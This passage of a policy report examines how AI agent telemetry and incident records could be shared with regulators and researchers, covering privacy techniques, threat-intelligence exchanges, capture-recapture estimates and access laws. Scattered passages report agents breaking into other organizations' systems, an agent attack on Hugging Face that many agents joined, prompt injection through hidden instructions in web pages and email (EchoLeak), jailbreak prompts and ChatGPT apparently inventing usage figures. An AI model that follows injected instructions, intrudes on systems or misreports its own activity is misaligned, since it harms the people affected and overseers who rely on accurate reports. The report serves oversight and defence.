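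Noise of that size is about 0.02% of the total for a company that counts 12,000 events, but about 24% for one that counts 12. With a true count of 12, the published figure would fall between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time, so a real rise from 12 to 18 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A true count of zero would be published as more than 3 about 11% of the time. Better engineering can't solve this, because the method is designed to hide whether any one person's record is present, and a single failure may be one such record.

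The calculation also understates the noise needed, because one customer's agents could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. If each customer could add up to 100 events, the standard deviation would rise to about 283. The count of 12,000 would still be accurate to within a few percent, but the count of 12 would be meaningless. The company could count affected customers instead of events, but then a customer with one failure would look the same as one with a thousand.

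Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. If a company publishes ten such counts about the same people, the combined ε can reach 5, and e^5 is about 148. Yearly totals would weaken the guarantee less than monthly ones and would make the noise smaller relative to the count, but a regulator would wait longer for a warning.

Differential privacy therefore suits counting common events, such as agents' requests for approval. Serious failures are usually rare, and a noisy count of them can't show what went wrong, so somebody has to read the transcripts.

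### Reading the records where they are

One alternative is secure on-site analysis, in which outsiders read the transcripts on the holder's computers and take away only results that someone has checked for private information. They can see rare cases in full, and no copy of the transcripts leaves the site. The assessors whom OpenAI agreed to host in November 2026 have a version of this arrangement.

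The New York Times case shows how controlled access can go wrong. In 2024 OpenAI let the plaintiffs search its training data (not users' conversations) on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The plaintiffs complained that their work was disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some software. They also told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs had requested the change that wiped the folders, were storing their work on a temporary drive and only needed to rerun their searches. On either account, the plaintiffs depended on OpenAI, the opposing party, to keep the equipment working.

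An outsider who reads the records on site still sees personal data, so the holder still needs a lawful basis for granting access and a contract that forbids misuse. On-site reading is also slow, so it is better for investigating a few hundred suspicious runs than for monitoring millions.

### China's divided identity register

Sometimes an outsider only needs to know whose agent did something. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company had plenty of evidence but didn't know whose agent was responsible. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that makes agents traceable without revealing their owners to the websites they visit.

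A person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The service sends a reference number, but not the person's name, to the State Information Center, a body under the country's economic planning agency. The center links that number to each agent the person registers and gives each agent a digital credential. Websites that require accountability check the credential on each call and keep a record of it.

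The center knows which agents belong to the number, and the ministry can match the number to a name, but neither has the other's information. To trace a harmful agent, a legal authority must get the number from the center and then the name from the ministry. If a stranger's price-checking agent overloaded a shop's server, the shop would have a record tying the requests to a registered agent but would have to ask the authorities to identify the owner.

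The division protects people well against companies and against a leak at either agency, but not against the state, because both agencies belong to the same government and nothing technical stops an authority that can compel both. The system doesn't notify the person, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse. In setting out all of these weaknesses, He and colleagues concede that a design requiring several parties' cryptographic keys would resist abuse better.

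The researchers are equally open about their own position, writing that "we built and operate the thing we assess". Two of the four work at the State Information Center and the national internet registry, which help run the system. Outsiders can't reproduce it. The paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no usage figures. The researchers promise to report misuse and the number of traces, whether or not the results are flattering, but some of those figures are government data that they may not be allowed to release. Their argument depends on courts that effectively restrain the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China's courts do.

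The register would also miss many agents because registration is voluntary, and someone could pay another person to register an agent for them. It records the owner but not what the agent was told to do, so an investigator would still need the transcript.

### When the log is about an employee

An agent's transcript is often also a record of a person's work. Hou and colleagues describe a senior engineer who gets acceptable code from an agent in two or three requests, while a junior colleague averages nine and gives up three times. A manager could use this information to offer training or to decide whom to dismiss.

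Hou and colleagues propose that employees opt in and be able to withdraw, and that managers see only figures for groups above a minimum size. Companies would delete raw transcripts after a set period and never use the data to rank individuals. Their tool merges records on the programmer's machine so that prompts don't go to an outside collector. These are sensible defaults, though employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks. As in Clio, minimum group sizes can also hide one agent's dangerous action, which may be the case a safety team most needs to see.

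Regulators have punished excessive monitoring at work. ICLE cites a €32 million French fine against Amazon's logistics arm. France's highest administrative court later reduced the fine. A company that collected agent logs for security and then used them to rate its staff would make it harder for others to collect such logs.

### A breach at whoever receives the data

Each additional copy of a transcript is another that could be stolen, and the groups best placed to study agents are often much smaller than the companies they study. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March, a researcher's AI-written app silently switched off its login check, and attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work also involves very heavy use and many error messages.

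In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. A bug in the tool could have given access to unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model outputs that didn't belong in that database. The attackers tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug.

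METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a head of security. The exposed data came from tests rather than customers, but the same mistake with customers' transcripts could have been far more serious.

A recipient's suppliers can also expose shared data. In August 2026 an attacker used a previously unknown flaw in Metabase, a data analysis service, to create access keys on two customers' systems (Al-Sakran, 2026, *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*). The software company Cypress (2026), which used Metabase internally, had to notify organizations affected by the incident. Neither company's report concerned AI agents, but a research group that loads transcripts into an outside analysis service takes the same kind of risk.

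These cases are a reason to share the smallest useful set of data, delete it when the work ends and keep the most sensitive transcripts on site. They don't show that data is safest with developers, who have breaches too.

### Is privacy an excuse?

In a November 2025 letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) in the copyright case against OpenAI called the company's concern for users "simply a pretext". Their later motion offers some support, alleging that by June 2023 OpenAI had already removed identifying details from 78 million conversations for its own research, yet later argued that preparing 20 million for the plaintiffs would be slow and costly. The motion also alleges that OpenAI had built tools to search conversations while telling the court that it had none suitable. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account and has said that its analysis answered a different question from theirs.

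Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, makes a different criticism, that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. Collecting less would protect users, but it would also leave less evidence of what AI systems do.

A company's privacy objection can be valid even when it is self-interested. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, those users had good reason to object. The judges also took privacy into account by ordering OpenAI to hand over a sample of de-identified conversations. In that case, privacy justified removing personal details and controlling access, but not withholding the sample.

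ICLE suggests a test that doesn't depend on motive. A restriction on security records is mostly avoidable friction if the records are used to detect or investigate breaches, reveal less than full content, and have limits on access, retention and reuse. It provides real protection if the records reveal much more than security requires, or if the restriction prevents their reuse for another purpose. The table extends this reasoning to what outsiders might request.

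| Request | How far privacy and confidentiality limit it | What better design can do |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs, runs searched and confirmed incidents | Very little, though companies may treat volumes as a business secret | Publish rounded figures or ranges |
| Counts of particular failures | Mainly when the counts are small | Add noise or combine periods, at a cost in detail |
| Tool names, times and error codes | Somewhat, because patterns can identify people | Replace account names and delete the data early |
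| The transcript of one incident | Strongly | Ask the customer, redact by hand or allow reading on site |
| Large samples of customers' transcripts | Very strongly | Allow supervised reading on site |
| Records under zero retention | Completely | Nothing for past runs |

Privacy and confidentiality limit sharing most for the transcripts that best explain a failure, and least for the totals needed to calculate how often failures happen. Anthropic has published one such total, the number of transcripts it searched for break-ins, without exposing anyone.

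## What does the sharing of cyber threat intelligence teach?

Threat intelligence is information about cyberattacks and attackers that organizations collect and exchange to defend themselves. Banks, hospitals and power companies have exchanged records of attacks for more than 25 years, even though the records can contain personal data and many of the companies compete. The practice shows that rivals can routinely share sensitive records, but also that a large shared collection can miss most of what it is supposed to cover.

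### How a warning travels

Suppose somebody emails the electricity supplier a file that installs spyware. The supplier's security staff can extract a few facts from the attack, which they call indicators. Examples are the address of the server that the spyware contacts and the file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents. Anyone else who receives the same file will calculate the same hash.

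The supplier can send its indicators to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership organization for one industry. The US government began encouraging industries to set up these centers in 1998, and electricity companies, banks, hospitals and airlines each have one. Each center's staff compare members' reports and send out warnings, often without naming the member that was attacked.

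Two standards let companies automate much of this sharing. STIX defines how to describe an indicator, the attack it belongs to and the suspected attacker, so that another company's software can read the description. TAXII defines how one computer offers these records and another collects them. With both in place, a second power company's firewall could block the spyware's server within minutes.

The sender can also attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the people who receive the warning directly may see it. Amber lets them pass it on within their organization and to clients who need it, green lets them share it with their wider community, and clear sets no limit. The labels have no legal force by themselves, but others may stop sending warnings to a member that ignores them.

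Companies can also use free public lists or buy intelligence from vendors. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) found in *A different cup of TI?* that leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

The US government runs its own exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that participants sign an agreement and connect a server, which receives indicators automatically. Most indicators come from government agencies, though companies can contribute too.

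### The 2015 Act, and whether it is still in force

Companies used to worry that they could be sued for sharing warnings about cyber threats. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about these threats with the government or one another. Companies must first remove personal information, and the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no violations of that rule.

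The Act's main protections cover three risks:

- **Liability.** People can't sue a company for sharing threat information, or for monitoring its own systems, in the ways the Act allows.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking competition law.
- **Disclosure.** The public can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests. The law firm Hunton adds that the Act also protects legal privilege and restricts how regulators may use what companies share.

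These protections cover the act of sharing information, but not the conduct it describes. If the supplier's warning revealed that its carelessness had let the attackers in, its customers could still sue over that carelessness.

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. It remained lapsed until November 12, when Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until February 3, when President Trump signed a renewal through September that *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive to the original expiry date. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to December 11.

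In early December 2026 the Act is in force, but it will lapse for a third time on December 11 unless Congress extends it. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech.

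The lapses are a small test of how much the law matters. Computer Weekly wrote that the first one seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing, and the government had planned to keep its own exchange online regardless, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). But the first lapse lasted only six weeks. Companies with established contracts and contacts may keep sharing for that long and still hesitate to join a new exchange without legal protection.

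### How much the lists miss

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators, and its subscribers would like to know what it leaves out. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files, mostly over eight months in 2017 and 2018, and found little overlap. Among addresses that scan the internet for weak points, 73% appeared in only one feed. For addresses involved in spam, malware and several other kinds of attack, the figure was over 97%.

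Low overlap suggests that each feed misses a lot, but measuring how much requires a more complete record to compare it with. Li and colleagues had such a record for scanning, from the University of California, San Diego, which monitors a block of more than 16 million internet addresses. Most of these addresses are unused, so a computer that contacts many of them in quick succession is probably scanning at random. In three months the monitor recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Many of the missing scanners were small, and a defender might not care about those, but the feeds listed only about 10% of the larger ones.

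The feeds were also late and sometimes wrong. Most listed a typical scanner one to three days after the monitor had recorded it, and one took almost nine days. Twenty-one of the 47 address feeds included addresses belonging to popular websites. One listed GitHub, so a company that automatically blocked everything on that feed would have cut off its programmers' access to GitHub.

Most of those feeds were free or cheap. To study expensive ones, Bouwman and colleagues had to get around license terms that forbid customers to show the data to researchers. One of the researchers took an internship at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors, analyzed the data there and shared only the combined results. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for a group appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of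 indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, although that result rests on just 44 indicators.

In 14 interviews, customers' security staff said they valued short, carefully chosen lists because false alarms waste analysts' time. Few worried about what the lists left out. That is reasonable for a security team, because a list that stops a few attacks can be worth buying. But a regulator who wants to know how often agents fail needs more complete data and would accept some false alarms to get it. An exchange designed to please its members might therefore never produce the data that oversight requires.

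In a September 2024 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the government's exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. One important federal contributor had stopped sending indicators because of unspecified security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The 2015 Act was in force throughout, so legal protection alone didn't keep contributors sharing indicators.

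More encouraging evidence comes from the pandemic, when volunteers pooled information about online scams and attacks that exploited COVID-19. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) found that existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the web domains on the volunteers' blocklist by the time they were listed, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Sharing seems to have added most where the threat was new and the volunteers had a specific subject, although some of the domains that no other system had flagged may have been harmless. Misbehaving agents are also a new subject, so sharing information about them may help in the same way.

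All these measurements are several years old, and none concerns AI agents. But Li and colleagues found a similar lack of overlap in data from 2016, which suggests that the problem lasted.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many events are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 2% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 2% of all the fish in the lake.

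Suppose that a software vendor has a list of 1,000 agent incidents, a security company has a list of 800, and 20 incidents are on both. The security company has recorded 20 of the vendor's 1,000 incidents, or 2%. If it catches the same share of all incidents, its 800 are 2% of the total:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 1,000 × 800 ÷ 20 = 40,000

The two companies have 1,780 different incidents between them, so more than 95% would be on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 matches, and a true total anywhere from about 26,000 to 65,000 could produce that overlap by chance.

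In one five-month comparison by Bouwman and colleagues, the two vendors had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13% of one vendor's list and 1.3% of the other's. The lists therefore had about 340 and 3,400 entries. The same formula gives a total of about 26,000 indicators, of which the two vendors together would have found roughly one in seven.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second list. Dramatic incidents tend to get onto both. Suppose there are 40,000 incidents, of which 1,000 are dramatic and the rest are ordinary. The vendor finds 500 of each kind, and the security company finds 400 of each. If the overlap within each group is due to chance, the lists share about 200 dramatic incidents and five ordinary ones. With lists of 1,000 and 800 entries and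 an overlap of 205, the formula gives a total of about 3,900. That estimate misses nine-tenths of the incidents because almost all the matches come from the small dramatic group.

Lists can also overlap too little. If one security company protects banks and the other protects hospitals, both could keep excellent records and still have no incidents in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Missed matches also reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. If the vendor and the security company shared 40 incidents but recognized only 20 of them, they would estimate 40,000 instead of the correct 20,000. False alarms raise the estimate too, because they lengthen the lists without adding matches.

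### Which holders' lists are worth matching

For this purpose, the lists must come from companies that handle the same runs at different points in the chain, such as a developer and the websites its agents reach, or an agent vendor and its clients. Comparing lists from two developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would be nearly useless because each logs its own models, so few incidents could appear on both lists.

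Even then, matching records of agent behavior is harder than matching records of attacks. Two companies can check automatically whether they have the same file by comparing hashes. But a developer's record and a website's record of the same agent run usually have no identifier in common, as in the Hugging Face case.

Matched records would be useful even if nobody trusted an estimate of the total. Counting the confirmed incidents across the lists, without duplicates, gives a minimum. Matching also shows how often the people affected notice. The first two organizations that Anthropic reached about its break-ins had not noticed them, but two cases are too few to give a rate. If developers could match 500 confirmed incidents to the victims' logs and complaints, they would learn what share the victims had detected, how long detection took and which kinds they missed.

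A holder can also check how complete one record is by comparing it with another, as Li and colleagues did with the university's monitor and Wijk and colleagues did with the agents' message board. The second record must be made independently of the first, but it doesn't have to list every incident.

### Where the comparison with attacks breaks down

Attack indicators are easy to share because they are short, look the same to everyone and concern an outside enemy. The record of an agent's failure may be a transcript of millions of tokens, and whether the agent failed can depend on one line of its instructions. The record also implicates the company that shares it, whereas a company that reports an attack can present itself as a victim, even if it has to admit that its defenses were poor.

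How well the comparison works depends on what happened to the agent.

| What happened | What a company could share | What others could do with it | Who looks bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides instructions in a web page to hijack agents | The page's address and the hidden text | Block the page and search their own logs for it | Mainly the attacker |
| An agent breaks into another organization's systems | Network addresses, times, methods and stolen credentials | Check whether the same agent reached them | The company running the agent, and perhaps the developer |
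| An agent changes the wrong customer's address | The task, the instructions, the tool calls and what the customer had asked for | Test whether their own agents make the same mistake | The deployer, the agent vendor and perhaps the developer |

Existing exchanges would need almost no changes to handle the hidden instructions. They could also handle much of the evidence about a break-in, because the victim's security staff need the same facts whether the attacker was a person or an agent. The wrong address involves nothing to block, so another electricity supplier could learn from that case only if somebody described it well enough to turn it into a test.

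The 2015 Act also probably covers only some of these cases. It applies to threats to the security of computer systems, which probably includes a break-in by an agent but not a mistake an agent makes while using a valid login. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to expand the Act's definitions when renewing it.

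An ISAC exists to help its members defend themselves, and it keeps their reports from the public so that members will be candid. An ISAC for agent failures could make agents safer without giving journalists and researchers any information. The Act's limits on disclosure and regulatory use would similarly restrict anything shared under its protection. Companies may need these limits before they will share anything, but a government that relied on such an exchange for oversight would be unable to use the evidence for some purposes.

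### Exchanges for AI companies

AI developers already have a private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This information is more closely related to agent misconduct than a list of suspicious addresses, and the members hold the records that matter most for incidents in testing and internal use.

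Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. In 2026, Anthropic began searching its old tests only after OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face attack, so public disclosure seems to have prompted the search. An earlier private warning might have started it sooner, but OpenAI may not have understood the attack in time to give one. The case is therefore weak evidence against the Forum.

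The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader exchange, an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. More than a year later, its status is unclear. CISA, the part of the department with the most experience of such exchanges, has no place on the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts worry the task force could struggle without CISA when it works with companies that run critical infrastructure.

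*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that proposed instead that the government treat AI as a critical industry in its own right and make CISA responsible for helping to protect it. That would give developers access to federal security services. But the report focuses on protecting models and data centers from attack, not on attacks by models.

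The task force has a similar focus. On November 12 it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports would be useful, and some might involve an agent that nobody had told to attack. But a bank would have no reason to report that its own agent had paid the wrong person. An AI-ISAC designed this way would mainly collect evidence about outside attackers, which companies already know how to share.

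### Would sharing break competition law?

Competitors that exchange information can use it to fix prices or divide up a market, so companies' lawyers are wary of any arrangement between rivals. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause such problems, because the information is usually technical and has little in common with prices or business plans. The 2015 Act then exempted this sharing from antitrust law. Neither the 2014 statement nor the exemption was designed for developers comparing how often their own products misbehave.

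A lawsuit has made the subject more sensitive. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development, which the plaintiffs consider an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

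The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to produce less, so even a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't make it illegal to warn a rival about a dangerous incident. A cautious lawyer might still advise against joining a new exchange while the case continues. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for ordinary incident reports, because a description of how an agent escaped its test environment contains little that would help anyone set prices.

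Rates are harder to share because calculating them requires the number of runs each company's agents made. For a company that charges by use, that number is close to a sales figure, and monthly figures would show rivals how fast each product was growing. Developers could reduce this risk by giving their figures to an independent body that publishes only combined or delayed totals.

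## How could agent telemetry be shared?

An exchange between companies could warn its members about one another's failures without informing regulators, researchers or the public. Other designs would send data outside the industry, but they differ in what data they would send, how often, and whether anyone but the company could check it.

| Design | What moves | From whom to whom | How often | Who checks it |
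|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | A label showing that an agent is acting, and perhaps which one | Company running the agent to the website or service it uses | With each labeled action | The service, perhaps with help from a certifying body |
| Real-time monitoring | Alarms about suspicious actions | Company running the agent to the user, and sometimes to the authorities | As the agent acts | The company itself |
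| Activity logs | Some or all of the agent's inputs and outputs | Companies that run agents or provide tools to investigators | On request | The investigators |
| Government-linked monitoring | Usage figures and incident reports | Model hosts and makers of AI products to a government | Regularly, or through surveys | Officials and the researchers they fund |
| Data donation | A user's own history | User to researchers | Once, or continuously through a browser extension | The researchers |
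| Transparency reports | Summary statistics | Company to the public | Periodically | Usually nobody with the underlying records |
| Direct sharing | Logs, or answers to questions about them | Company to approved researchers | For each project | The researchers |
| Live metrics | Selected readings from the developer's own telemetry | Developer to regulator | Continuously | The regulator or an auditor |
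| Incident files | Logs, software versions and details of tools | Developers and deployers to investigators | After an incident | The investigators |

### Labels, alarms and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, but calls for more research before anyone implements them. It focuses on agents that a company runs for its users, because that company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs.

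An identifier could be as simple as an extra line in the request an agent sends to a website. The company running the agent would decide which actions carry the identifier (a purchase, say, but not a search) and who can see it. The company could also attach an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, its underlying model and the people responsible for it. If a price-checking agent overloaded a shop's server, the shop could report the agent's identifier, and a regulator could use the card to find the company and ask it to switch the agent off. In the attack on Hugging Face, an identifier would have helped only if OpenAI's systems had attached it somewhere the agents couldn't remove it.

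Real-time monitoring checks each action as the agent takes it. The company can pause an action until the user confirms it. Nobody has to store a log, so this also works for customers who have arranged zero retention. The method suits clear rules, such as a spending limit, but misses harm that builds up slowly. For example, an agent that screens job applicants might turn down qualified people from one group for a year without any single rejection looking wrong.

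To find that kind of harm, investigators need logs that they can combine and that companies keep for a long time. The paper would limit access in two ways. Investigators might get only totals, records without names, or full records. They might also have to use approved searches or give a compelling reason for each record, and an independent third party could rule on requests that would identify people. There is a precedent in finance, where the US commodities regulator collects identifying information on traders whose business exceeds a threshold.

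Alan Chan, the paper's lead author, and other researchers later suggested in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that agents themselves could report incidents involving other agents. The company running an agent often can't see the effects of the agent's actions, but other agents that interact with it might. Such a system would need a way to file reports, filter out floods of spurious ones, and analyze the rest. The Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, because most of the agents that could have reported it joined in. Agents from different developers that haven't interacted before may report more reliably, but nobody has shown that they do.

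### What a government could collect

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to connect information on which industries use a model, what people do with the products built on it, and what harm follows. For example, if complaints about wrongly closed electricity accounts rose in one region, comparing them with a list of suppliers that use an agent might show that the complaints began when several suppliers adopted the same product. Neither the complaints nor the list would implicate an agent on its own.

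Drug monitoring is a partial model for sharing agent telemetry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the effects of drugs across the population, links them to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning to the label or take a drug off the market. Research on hospitals suggests that incident reporting works best when standard corrective action follows. In transport, accident investigation boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. These examples suggest that collecting data does little good unless somebody has the staff and authority to act on it. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill keeps the same composition for years, while an agent can change whenever its vendor updates the model or its owner connects a new tool.

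Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could start requesting and the drawbacks of each. Figures on use by industry would show where an economy depends on a few models, but might also show competitors where to expand. Counts of refused requests and closed accounts would help to measure misuse, but a company could make its figures look better by detecting less misuse. Governments could begin with voluntary requests, although the companies on the best terms with officials would probably provide the most. Britain already has a stronger option, because its Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys.

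Surveys and yearly reports may be too slow for products that change every month. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the EU's AI Act because it generally lets companies meet their duty to update risk assessments with periodic reports. The paper argues for ongoing visibility into how agents behave, and for regulators with the staff and technology to use it.

*OpenAI's Telemetry*, a blog post, suggests that a developer could give the regulator a secure connection to selected metrics from its own telemetry. The developer already uses these metrics to run its business, so it would have little extra to collect, and the regulator could see what the developer is trying to improve. But many of the post's examples, such as response time, cost per request and user satisfaction, measure service performance. An agent that moved the wrong customer quickly and cheaply would still improve response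 time and cost per request. Records of which safety filters had fired, which the post also mentions, would be more useful.

The post shows why somebody has to check such figures. Its author asked ChatGPT for metrics on their own use, then downloaded the conversation data and calculated the metrics separately. ChatGPT had reported 24 active days in a month, but the data showed 29. Most of the other statistics didn't match either, and the author suspected that ChatGPT had made some of them up. A regulator would need figures taken directly from the logging system rather than from a model.

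### Three routes to researchers

Outside researchers could get data from users, published reports or the companies' own records. Nicholas (2024) compares these routes in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. The report covers consumer chatbots but not services sold to businesses.

Users can donate their histories by downloading and sharing them, by letting researchers fetch them from the company, or by installing a browser extension that copies what appears on the screen. In the WildChat project, researchers offered free access to OpenAI models in return for people's conversations. They found that publicly available prompts for getting around the model's safety rules worked in about 70% of users' attempts. Volunteers aren't typical users, so such figures may not hold for everyone. Donation also works less well for agents,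 because the electricity supplier can't consent for the customers whose letters its mail agent reads.

A transparency report reveals much less about individuals. Nicholas describes two kinds. In the first, the company answers questions from outside experts. In the second, it groups its own records and publishes the most common uses. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code are close to the second kind. An energy regulator would want the first, because it could ask how many address changes agents had made and how many were later reversed. But the company still controls the answers. Microsoft was the first company to publish an AI transparency report under the voluntary commitments governments negotiated, and Nicholas found that the report consisted largely of "marketing language and decontextualized statistics".

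Direct sharing gives the fullest picture. A company can let researchers analyze records in a monitored environment, or run their queries for them and return the results. Nicholas points out that drug companies share clinical trial data under FDA rules, and that utilities have given researchers data on electricity use without exposing customers. AI companies have a commercial reason to be more reluctant, because competitors could use shared conversations to train rival models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $300 to train a model on 70,000 conversations that people had posted online, and it came fairly close to the best commercial models.

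Researchers don't always need every kind of record. According to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), guidance from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, inputs and outputs may be enough to investigate unlawful discrimination, but studying how someone could misuse a powerful model may require far deeper access. A request for one kind of record is also harder to refuse than a request for all of them.

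### What happened with social media data

The closest precedent is researchers' years-long effort to get data from social media companies. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts behind Ad Observer, a New York University project in which volunteers installed a browser extension to share the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The agency replied that the agreement did not require the shutdown and, as Nicholas recounts, criticized Facebook for using it "as a pretext to advance other aims".

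Data that a company hands over willingly can also mislead. In the same year, Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given academics to study how people share political news left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it hadn't classified. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem because the numbers didn't match a report that Facebook had published. The message board in the Hugging Face investigation was likewise a second record that showed what the first one lacked.

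Access to a good dataset may still not be enough. For a series of studies of the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics and gave them the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and found little effect on political polarization. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in the same journal that Meta had made emergency changes during the experiment to its ordinary feed, which the comparison group used, and that these changes had temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in it. Guess and colleagues stood by their results.

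Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the research rigorous but described it as "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model. The dispute also shows that researchers need a record of changes to the system as well as the data. If an agent's error rate falls in May, they need to know whether the vendor replaced the model in April.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets national regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers get access to nonpublic data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers studying systemic risks apply to a regulator, which vets them and then requires the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request, for example to protect trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make them. This route opened only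 in October 2025. An older provision gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform, and companies have resisted even that. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Those early results show that a legal right to data needs enforcement, but they reveal little about what researchers can learn from nonpublic records. Article 40 may not help much with agents either. Nicholas thought that a chatbot with enough users might count as a search engine, but that the law might exclude its conversations as private. The law would not cover the electricity supplier's mail agent either way.

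### What investigators need after a failure

All these routes are better at showing how people use AI than why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes files designed to explain such failures. It traces them to the system (its training, standing instructions and surrounding software), the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and the agent's own errors, such as overlooking a fact or misunderstanding a request.

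The paper separates what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would include the exact version of the model, the tools available and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete log, the history of changes to the software, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. It could delete most logs after a standard period but would keep them longer if somebody reported an incident.

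The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices described the attack but not whether Copilot had confused the instructions with the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those are different problems, and outsiders can't tell without the logs whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

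For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on an attack against an agent should contain, and arrived at 17 elements. These separate the tools the agent could have used from those it did use, and the independence its owner allowed from the independence it exercised. The researchers also warn that detailed reports create risks, such as someone attacking a company mainly to force it to disclose secrets in the report that follows. They therefore think companies should disclose only part of the evidence they log, and prefer fixed categories to free text.

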